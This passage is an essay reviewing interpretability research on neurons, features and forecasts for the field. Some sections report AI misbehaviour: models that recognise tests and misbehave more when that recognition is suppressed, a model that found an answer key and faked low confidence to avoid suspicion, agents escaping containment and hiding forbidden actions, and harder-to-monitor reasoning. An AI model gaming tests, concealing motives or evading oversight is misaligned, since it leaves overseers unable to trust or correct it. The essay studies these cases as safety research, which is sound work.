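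In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI tried to label neurons automatically. GPT-4 read passages marked with a GPT-2 neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. A model then guessed the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the team compared the guesses with the real values. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

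Results like this led researchers to look for units other than neurons. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and extracted features with a sparse autoencoder instead. In May 2024, Anthropic did the same with a version of Claude. *i am the golden gate bridge* describes features that responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures. When the team strongly amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described itself as the bridge and mentioned it in almost every answer. Amplifying a feature that responds to scam emails could make Claude write them. These experiments show that the features affect the output, but amplifying a feature so strongly reveals little about what it does at ordinary strength.

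Attribution graphs, which Anthropic presented in March 2025, connect features into a diagram of how a model answers one prompt. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates features for Texas, which then help to produce "Austin". The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The quarter is therefore a success rate for partial explanations, not the share of the model or its behaviour that has been explained.

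### What 90% of neuron poles means

By 2026, several groups had returned to studying neurons. Cammarata audited Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and estimated that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

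A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. In these models, an activation of 3 adds three times the neuron's vector to the residual stream, while an activation of −2 adds twice the opposite vector. Later layers can tell the two apart, so it makes sense to label them separately. But a neuron with an unrelated job on each side then counts as two clean poles. If the two sides were independent, both would have one main job in

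0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of neurons, and many of those neurons would have two jobs in all.

The 90% also depends on how one treats weak activations. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines of the period, which could count as one job or several depending on the definition. The audit tool also made mistakes. It found seemingly unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He offers the overall score as a rough guide and says he kept it because early readers wanted a number.

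Cammarata contrasts his result with the 1.7% from 2023 and with a rating exercise by Bricken and colleagues, in which the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14. He attributes the difference to better tools and modern models. Part of it comes from a change of standard. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 6 for "Titanic", 4 for "voyage", 4 for "steamship", 2 for "harbour" and 0 for two unrelated words. The explanation "the Titanic" separates the first word from the other five, whose average is 2. Predicting 6 for the first and 2 for each of the others leaves a squared error of 16, against a total variation of 29.3, so the explanation captures

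1 − 16 ÷ 29.3 = 45%.

This neuron would fail the 2023 test but could easily count as having one main job under the 2026 test. Running both tests on the same neurons would show how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% is real. inneratom-ai, who tested other parts of Goodfire's case in November 2026, plan a labelling study of the 90% figure.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Goodfire's companion paper relies less on one person's judgement. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. For every token, the team kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer, set the rest to zero, and measured the model's loss:

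loss = −log(probability given to the correct next token), averaged over many tokens.

The loss rose by 2.9%. A starting loss of 2.00, for example, would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. A model that works adequately with only 7.8% of its active neurons would be much easier to study, since researchers could ignore most neurons at any given moment.

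The 7.8% leaves out a shared expert that runs for every token, which the team did not touch. inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted. That is what one would get if the shared expert has 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) = 18%.

When they ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

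An average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities, as overall accuracy did when researchers removed single neurons from scene classifiers. The weak activations in a language model could matter a lot for a few kinds of text, and those might be the kinds a safety researcher cares about.

Tigges and colleagues also traced strong activations on particular passages, identifying which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that is far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This work goes beyond grade 1 because it concerns how a neuron gets its activation and what the network does with it. It falls short of a full reading of the weights because tracing a neuron on a set of passages cannot rule out another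 role in other passages.

The team's research agents used the neuron descriptions to write new text, and some of it activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. In vision, however, synthetic images also produced extreme activations but helped people less than photographs did. The simulation test is therefore more informative, and its 73% recovery for strong activations shows that the descriptions are useful but incomplete.

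### Larger models use more neurons at once

The figures from Goodfire's paper come from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, to find how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models are dense, meaning they have no router and run every neuron for every token. The table covers the four dense families.

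| Family | Smallest and largest model, by weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed therefore still rose about twentyfold, which makes larger models harder to study.

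In the largest Gemma 3, a single token requires almost 29 times as many neurons as InceptionV1 has in total. Reading their labels at one minute each would take about 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Much of that work would carry over to other tokens, and software can read labels faster than people. But a person could not hold all those labels in mind as an explanation of one prediction.

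Answering a narrower question takes far fewer neurons. Researchers at Transluce found in November 2025 that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. An explanation of verb agreement can leave out the many other things a model computes while it chooses the verb.

inneratom-ai also found a reason why the neurons of mixture-of-experts models may look cleaner than they are. If a router sends an expert mainly numbers, that expert's neurons will fire mainly for numbers whatever they compute. In two such models, the team sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent clarity therefore came from the sorting. The team has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may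 not carry over.

### What neurons add to the output

Most labels describe the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, instead studied what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fires when a prompt asks about a password-cracking program and when one asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Without the answers, the mixture of prompts looks arbitrary. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

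In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts together about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence that outputs are easier to label than inputs, though the network's design makes that likely, because a neuron always adds the same vector, changing only its strength and sign, while the passages that activate it can vary without limit. A safety researcher would often need to understand both the inputs and the outputs, because the label "adds John" does not explain how the neuron detected a question about the Gospel.

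Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. A label for an output may therefore still be valid several layers later, which would save researchers from translating between layers. Facts were harder to explain because making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A complete explanation of how a model recalls one fact would have to include all of them and show how their contributions combine.

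The labels already have practical uses. In a second study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen by their labels to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training. The study found that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it, a useful finding that did not require understanding the whole model.

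### How 90% and 0.01% can both be sincere

In October 2026, one researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which was summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review. The essay appeared after a summer in which AI agents had escaped containment and caused disruption on the internet, so the industry was eager for better ways to oversee its models. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, summarized the essay for general readers as claiming that people can precisely map how AI models "think".

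Other researchers were skeptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as difficult as before. Potts supports the field, and defended interpretability research against its critics in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

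The two percentages differ by a factor of 9,000, but they measure different things. Cammarata counted how many neuron poles have one main job, which is grade 1. Hilton was talking about inner workings, which include how billions of weights combine to produce behaviour. Suppose that one reads Hilton's figure as a share of weights. In a model the size of Qwen3-32B, 0.01% is

32,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 3,200,000 weights.

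The hand-made circuit for curve detection in InceptionV1 had around 50,000 parameters. Researchers could explain 60 circuits of that size in Qwen3-32B and still be below Hilton's figure, even if they had a good label for nearly every neuron.

The Circuits team judged that it understood 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, but it explained the weights of only a few per cent of the network. The same gap is probably wider in language models, because new tools label neurons automatically while no comparable tool explains all the connections between them.

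Potts's "hunch" was also a fair description in October, and Cammarata himself calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. The companion paper and the studies by Shone and Dunlap and by inneratom-ai appeared three to six weeks after the replies. They considerably strengthen the claim that individual neurons are useful units, but they do little to answer Hilton, because none of them measures how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain from its weights.

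| Grade | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1: labels | About 30% of InceptionV1's neurons; 99 to 100% of the last layer of a redesigned network | About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B |
| 2: computation | A few per cent of InceptionV1 | Induction heads and the traced roles of many neurons, with no measured share of the weights |
| 3: whole behaviours | None from pixels to label | Close for some simple tasks in small models trained to be easy to read |
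| 4: whole network | None | None |

All the percentages for grade 1 are the researchers' own judgements, and the last two in that row come from the same person. Language models have arguably moved ahead of vision models at grade 3, but only because researchers trained special models for the purpose.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal before any of the 2026 results on neurons. In December 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress, including its own, had disappointed it, and that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter. Those behaviours involve large models that reason at length, use tools and act over many steps. An explanation of how a model picks one token covers very little of that process.

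The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured success by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but did not know how to interpret the remaining error or how small it had to be. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows about a person or place.

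Another obstacle was self-repair, in which other components take over the function of one that researchers switch off. The team also saw no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones. It concluded that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on a concrete safety problem and checking the results against a measurable task, though it did not rule out full reverse-engineering.

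Its main example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used it as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the same case to argue for tying research to concrete safety goals.

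Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team also changed course because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to reach, while translating internal activity into text was working better.

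One tool of the second kind is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

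The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model, so this method carries the same risk as the heat maps of the 2010s, which people trusted because they were easy to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, which is more than most early makers of heat maps did. But even an accurate description shows only what information an activation contains, not how the weights produced the activation, so researchers can make rapid progress with such tools without moving language models closer to grade 4.

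Both changes of direction resemble the end of the Circuits project in 2021, when the main researchers left InceptionV1 largely unexplained because another subject had become more important. But the DeepMind team had also come to doubt that the original goal was within reach, whereas the Circuits team still thought its method could work, and that difference matters for a forecast.

### The case for continuing

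Gao defended the original goal of full understanding within about a week of the DeepMind team's announcement. He compares practical methods to finding a software fault by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many mistaken assumptions at once. The difference would matter most where two explanations predict the same behaviour. An honest model and a scheming one may give identical answers, in which case testing their behaviour cannot tell them apart. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new kind of model is about to break it.

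Gao's evidence of progress is work at OpenAI on models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. For behaviours about as complex as the indirect-object task, the team found circuits of only half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The GPT-2 circuit for that task has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. He says a person can often understand one of the new circuits fully in a day.

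The OpenAI team also used a harder test. To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations and see whether the behaviour survives. For the GPT-2 circuit, the averages came from sentences of the same type, so they could still carry information that all those sentences share, such as that someone is giving something to someone. The OpenAI team took its averages from the full range of training text, which removes most of this shared information.

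These are probably the most complete explanations of behaviour in any language model, but they come from models built to be explained. Gao thinks the methods could be extended to existing models, though nobody had yet shown this. Even in the specially built models, randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a network by its best examples. This contrasts with Cammarata's finding that most neurons in ordinary models are clear. The two may be using different standards, since Gao wants explanations that can replace the real activations without harming the model. He writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures his field has devised.

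A commenter on the post objected that the goal is unattainable because AI models absorb more detail from the world than any person can hold. Even answering one question with certainty, the commenter argued, would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. This is a good argument against reaching grade 4 if "understood" means that one person understands everything. It is weaker if a group of people and programs can share the work, as engineers do with large software systems. Another commenter worried that practical methods are also limited, because developers who optimize against a warning signal train models to hide it. If so, the practical tools help only temporarily and do not replace the deeper explanation.

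Between 2022 and 2026, researchers judged that about 90% of neuron poles in one language model had one main job. They also came close to fully explaining a few simple behaviours in small, specially trained models. The share of weights they explained in large models has not been measured but is probably tiny, and they did not explain the complete path from a prompt to an answer in those models.

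## Forecasts about interpretability and how they have fared

People have been publishing forecasts about interpretability since at least 2019. To check one, a reader needs to know what outcome it predicts, by when, and who decides whether it happened. Many of the best-known forecasts leave out at least one of these.

### A curve without units

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out Olah's expectations in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote the post after long discussions with Olah but warned that it gives his own interpretation. It describes a curve of interpretability against capability. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent full concepts and use muddled ones instead. The concepts then become clearer until models reach about human level, after which the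 concepts start to become "quite alien". Olah's evidence that concepts become clearer with capability was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less capable model.

Olah's curve has no dates and no unit of interpretability, so nobody can score its accuracy, and later measurements conflict. In Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic test of 835 vision models, the more accurate classifiers tended to score lower on interpretability, which contradicts a rising curve. Cammarata found that neurons become more specific as networks grow, which supports a rising curve, but he also found the smallest networks understandable, whereas Olah's theory predicts that they would be confusing. Larger language models use a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, so they could count as either easier or harder to understand.

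Hubinger also reports that Olah thought full understanding was possible. The explanation might be as long as the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but people could read it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah guessed that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the kernel. Olah's expectation of full understanding has no deadline, so slow progress cannot prove it wrong.

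### Ten probabilities for one paper

Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, made much more precise forecasts. In May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published its sparse-autoencoder study of Claude, he gave probabilities for ten things the paper might do. The table shortens his wording, which Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces.

| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
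|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether a feature's inputs look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Strengthen or weaken hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fix a harmful behaviour found in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its features better than standard methods do | 20% | No |
| Show that a model loses abilities missing from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
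| Detect unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Fix a new fault missing from the autoencoder's training data | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model | 5% | No |

Casper then scored the paper, adding 1 − p for each item with probability p that the paper achieved and subtracting p for each one it did not. The first three items added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26, and the other seven subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations and was somewhat overhyped.

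This rule grades the paper, not the forecaster. The total is always the number of things the paper did minus the number Casper expected, in this case 3 − 3.74. Someone who gave every item a probability of 30% would have arrived at a total of exactly 0 without knowing anything about which items were likely. The usual test of a forecaster is the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

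where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Casper's ten forecasts score 0.022, while 30% on everything would score 0.21. He was therefore very good at telling what the paper would do from what it would not.

The −0.74 is weak evidence that the paper disappointed. If the ten items were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 1 in either direction. Casper's own probabilities left a good chance that none of the last seven would happen:

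0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 33%.

The split between the items matters more than the total. Casper expected the first three because researchers had already done similar things elsewhere. Most of the others would have shown that sparse autoencoders can compete with existing techniques. In *EIS XIII*, he objected that the paper's edits were hand-picked instead of drawn from a fixed list, and that they were not compared with any alternative method.

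The Manifold market asked whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as the Claude model in the paper. The market's creator presumed that they had not, allowed a short time for objections, and resolved it as "no". Since three had already happened, this means that between zero and four of the other seven did.

Later in 2024, Casper published eight new probabilities for what the next sparse-autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would achieve. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could, and between 10% and 20% to each of the others, such as finding new attacks on a model or detecting anomalies. Every item required a fair comparison with other techniques. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out that a laboratory with one good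 result would probably publish it on its own, so the number of items achieved by "the next paper" would depend on how the laboratory divided up its work. The commenter recommended using deadlines instead. Casper agreed and promised not to complain much if the next paper did a single thing really well. Although the eight forecasts describe clear outcomes, they don't set a suitable time for checking them.

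Casper also thought forecasters on the site Metaculus were too pessimistic when they gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders would beat other methods at a practical task within a year. Early evidence went against him. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognize concepts from a language model's activations in difficult conditions, such as having few examples. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that classifiers built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat the alternatives. Failure at this task doesn't rule out success at another, but it makes 63% look high.

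### Counting open problems

In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. By July 2023, the list recorded existing work on 12 of them. Traders on Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) bet on what share would have existing work by the start of 2025. In September 2024, with less than four months to go, their estimate was 23%, or 46 problems. The final count was 29, or 14.5%, which the market's creator rounded down to 14%, so the traders' estimate was more than 50% too high.

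This forecast is easy to score by counting the entries on a list, but the count is a poor measure of understanding. Although the title uses the word "solved", a problem counted if the list showed any existing work on it. Researchers may also have worked on other problems without updating the list. The market had only eight traders, who were betting play money, so their optimism is weak evidence of what experts expected.

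### A pattern unknown in 2006

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, set a much harder test in a prediction market. It resolves as "yes" if, by the end of 2026, anyone finds a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Locating the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France does not count, because early AI programs could store such facts. A map made of coordinates or a known statistical algorithm would not count either. When a trader asked which ability would need the right kind of explanation, Yudkowsky named "being able to talk like a person."

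Yudkowsky judges the outcome himself and has sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Traders put the chance of "yes" at 20% on 24 November 2025 and at 11% by 14 December, although only three more people had joined the roughly 800 already trading. A few large bets may explain the drop, and a year-old price does not reflect anything discovered in 2026. On 5 December 2026, the market had 26 days left to run.

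Most of the patterns that researchers have labelled in language models, such as those for Colorado or the Titanic, would clearly fail the test. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts are stranger, but DINOv2 processes pictures and the market covers only text models. *The Story So Far* (2026), an overview of interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a harder case. Anthropic's researchers calculated, for each word, the direction inside Claude that most increases its tendency to say that word later. These directions seem to carry the information that Claude can report about its own processing. When Claude has to name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the direction for "France" becomes active, even though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If the researchers insert "China" instead, Claude names China's currency.

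The overview compares this to the theory that the human mind has a "global workspace", where separate processes share their most important results. Psychologists had that theory well before 2006, so Yudkowsky would probably not accept the discovery. The market therefore looks likely to resolve as "no", but that result would be ambiguous. One trader suggested that language models might consist entirely of parts people already knew about. In that case, researchers could understand a model completely and the market would still resolve as "no".

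### Numbers and dates that nobody can check

Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026, down from 36% a year earlier. The rules allow no partial answers. The market resolves as "yes" when the research community broadly agrees that it fully understands the model, and it stays open until then, so there is no date on which "yes" can lose. As a commenter noted, this is a different question from the one in the title. The 33% comes from eight traders' bets on that outcome and doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 researchers understand. The rules are also unclear about how much understanding is enough, because one passage specifies "the majority" of the model's computations and another specifies all of them.

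In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He gave no probability of meeting the 2027 target and named no outside judge, and "by 2027" could refer to the beginning or the end of the year.

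The word "most" in Amodei's goal is harder to assess than the date, because nobody can calculate the share of problems a tool detects without knowing how many it misses. Planting the problems in advance would solve this. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Olah's group at OpenAI was already measuring its progress with a similar "auditing game" in 2019. In that game, one researcher might alter a network so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle, and another would have to find the change without seeing the network's mistakes. Amodei's goal would have a clear meaning if it required investigators to find more than 50 of 100 flaws of many kinds planted by outsiders, using only interpretability tools and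 raising few false alarms.

By September 2026, interpretability tools had caught some real problems. The Astral Codex Ten overview describes how Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test. A program that translates activations into English showed that the model deliberately gave the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. But these translators tend to guess when unsure, and they may miss misbehaviour unlike anything in their training. The tools still fall well short of reliably detecting most problems, so Anthropic will probably miss that goal if the deadline is the start of 2027.

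Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Eric Ho of Goodfire, makes the bolder forecast that researchers will "fully decode neural nets by 2028". If "decode" means grade 4, they have about two years to reach that grade for large models, and nobody has reached it even for InceptionV1. Cammarata could argue that they have almost finished if it means labelling nearly every neuron. Ho also has a commercial reason to be hopeful. The same page credits his team with disentangling superposition, but Cammarata now rejects superposition as the diagnosis for InceptionV1.

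AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts were less hopeful. Most thought it unlikely that users will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices in 2028. Checking this forecast would require a way to tell a true explanation from one that only sounds right, and the history of heat maps shows that people can go a long time without one.

In another market, 16 traders forecast the largest annual revenue a single company will get from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. They gave a 64% chance to at least $10 million. The market's creator will estimate the figure on 1 January 2030. Revenue is easier to measure than understanding, but a company can earn it with tools that explain very little.

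| Forecast | Deadline | Who decides | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's curve | None | Nobody | Cannot be scored |
| Casper's first ten items | Anthropic's May 2024 paper | Casper | 3 of 10 happened |
| At least eight of those ten | May 2025 | Market creator | No |
| Casper's next eight items | The next paper | Casper | No fixed date for scoring |
| Share of Nanda's 200 problems | Start of 2025 | A public list | 14% |
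| A pattern unknown in 2006 | End of 2026 | Yudkowsky | Open, probably "no" |
| Full understanding of GPT-2 | None | Consensus of researchers | Open |
| Detecting most model problems | "By 2027" | Nobody named | Not reached by September 2026 |
| Neural networks fully decoded | 2028 | Nobody named | Open and undefined |
| Users know a system's true reasons | 2028 | Nobody named | Open and hard to check |
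| Largest company revenue | 2028 | Market creator | Open |

Only three forecasts in the table have a result so far, and two of those are based on the same list of ten items. The results suggest that researchers kept producing demonstrations, but competitive practical uses arrived more slowly than enthusiasts hoped. All three forecasts ended by mid-2025, so they cannot show whether the neuron studies of late 2026 beat expectations.

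### The case for expecting little

Because so few forecasts have been settled, both pessimists and optimists argue from the history of the field's methods. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the pessimistic case that each new method has caused excitement and then failed to last. Two of its five examples, feature visualization and saliency maps, come from vision and did badly in later tests.

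The other three examples come from language models. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla that handle one task. Those parts did the task less well when the team slightly changed the format of the questions. Finally, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

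Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a reason to expect more failures. The weights of an advanced model can fill terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. They argue that if such an explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A summary can also leave out rare cases, which pose many of the risks. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Hendrycks and others have used this approach, called representation engineering, to make models more honest and harder to attack.

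The article's claim that no finding has stood the test of time is too strong. The account of InceptionV1's curve detectors has held up since 2020, and the hand-built circuit is stronger evidence for it than most of the failed methods had. Gorton later found more curve detectors, which added to the account without overturning it. The article also treats the failure of Guided Backpropagation, one kind of heat map, as a failure of saliency maps in general, although the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the same test.

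The argument about length is better, but it assumes that one person has to grasp the whole explanation at once, as does the similar objection to Gao's goal of full understanding. Parts of a network can also be much simpler than they look, as the symmetry in the hand-built curve circuit showed. But that circuit also supports the warning about rare cases, because the small weights it leaves out probably help with varied colours and textures.

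### The case for expecting more

Quintin Pope took the opposite view in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). He asks readers to imagine that an alien gives them a collection of unique AI systems. They cannot pause or copy the systems, can insert at most ten crude electrodes into each, and have only 1960s technology. Neuroscientists studied brains under roughly these conditions and learned more than most people would expect. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found regions of the rat brain where an electric current acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans ten years later.

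Evolution did nothing to make brains easy to study. Pope infers that systems can be both capable and fairly interpretable, and that engineers who aim for this should be able to do better than evolution. He suggests several reasons why artificial networks lag behind. Neuroscientists have put in more effort, and brains have much sparser connections, which may force each neuron to represent something more specific. A training technique called dropout may also do harm by randomly switching off neurons. If it switches off 10% of them, a concept stored in one neuron disappears a tenth of the time. To keep the concept available 99.9% of the time, the network has to store it in three:

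1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

Pope proposes measuring interpretability by switching off the neurons that researchers think store a fact and checking how far this suppresses it. Researchers could then use the measure to compare ways of training a model. He warns that a network trained to score well on it might learn to do so without becoming easier to understand.

The brain analogy is weaker than it looks. Finding a place in the brain where stimulation acts as a reward, like finding the feature that made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, shows that a part influences behaviour, but not how the system computes anything. One reader objected that relying on such a coarse match would be dangerous in a very capable AI. Pope replied that the example only has to show how much more interpretable brains are than current networks. He also conceded that some neuroscience results are selective or oversold.

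Pope's more specific ideas have had mixed success. OpenAI's models with very few connections contain much simpler circuits, as he would have predicted, but nobody has shown that such models can compete with the best ordinary ones. Cammarata's redesigned image classifier is a better example of a capable network that may be easier to interpret. But Pope also thought that larger networks tend to be more interpretable, and the human tests on nine vision models found no such trend.

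Potts disagrees with pessimists who think neural networks are impossible to understand. He argues that people built these networks, which are closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. The comparison has limits, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside a trained network. Potts also answers people who see no practical benefits by listing improvements that came from studying models, including Zeiler and Fergus's classifier and the register tokens in vision transformers. He credits interpretability with better ways of encoding word positions, which helped language models handle very long texts.

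That list refutes the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". But Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a model as interpretability, including informal experiments. By that standard, every improvement that someone thought about beforehand is a success for the field. He also notes that people once dismissed neural networks and number theory as irrelevant. People remember these examples because the fields succeeded, so they don't show how often dismissed fields succeed.

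Olah's version of the optimistic argument fits the history of vision research better. In 2019 he recalled that in 2013 many people thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and that when researchers made progress, sceptics said the methods would fail on the next kind of model. He is at least partly right about the early doubts, since Network Dissection refuted what Szegedy and colleagues had argued about the meaning of single neurons. But nobody has yet explained a whole network, so doubts about whether anyone will do so have not been refuted.

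On safety, Potts concedes most of the pessimists' case. People noticed from GPT-4o's behaviour that one version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI corrected this by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to offer, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

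The Mythos case a year later is closer to the success story he wanted, because a tool that read the model's activations revealed a motive that its answer concealed. The case gives less support to the idea of explaining a network neuron by neuron, because the tool is itself a neural network that nobody understands, and it reads a whole pattern of activations at once. Reading activations this way is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended.

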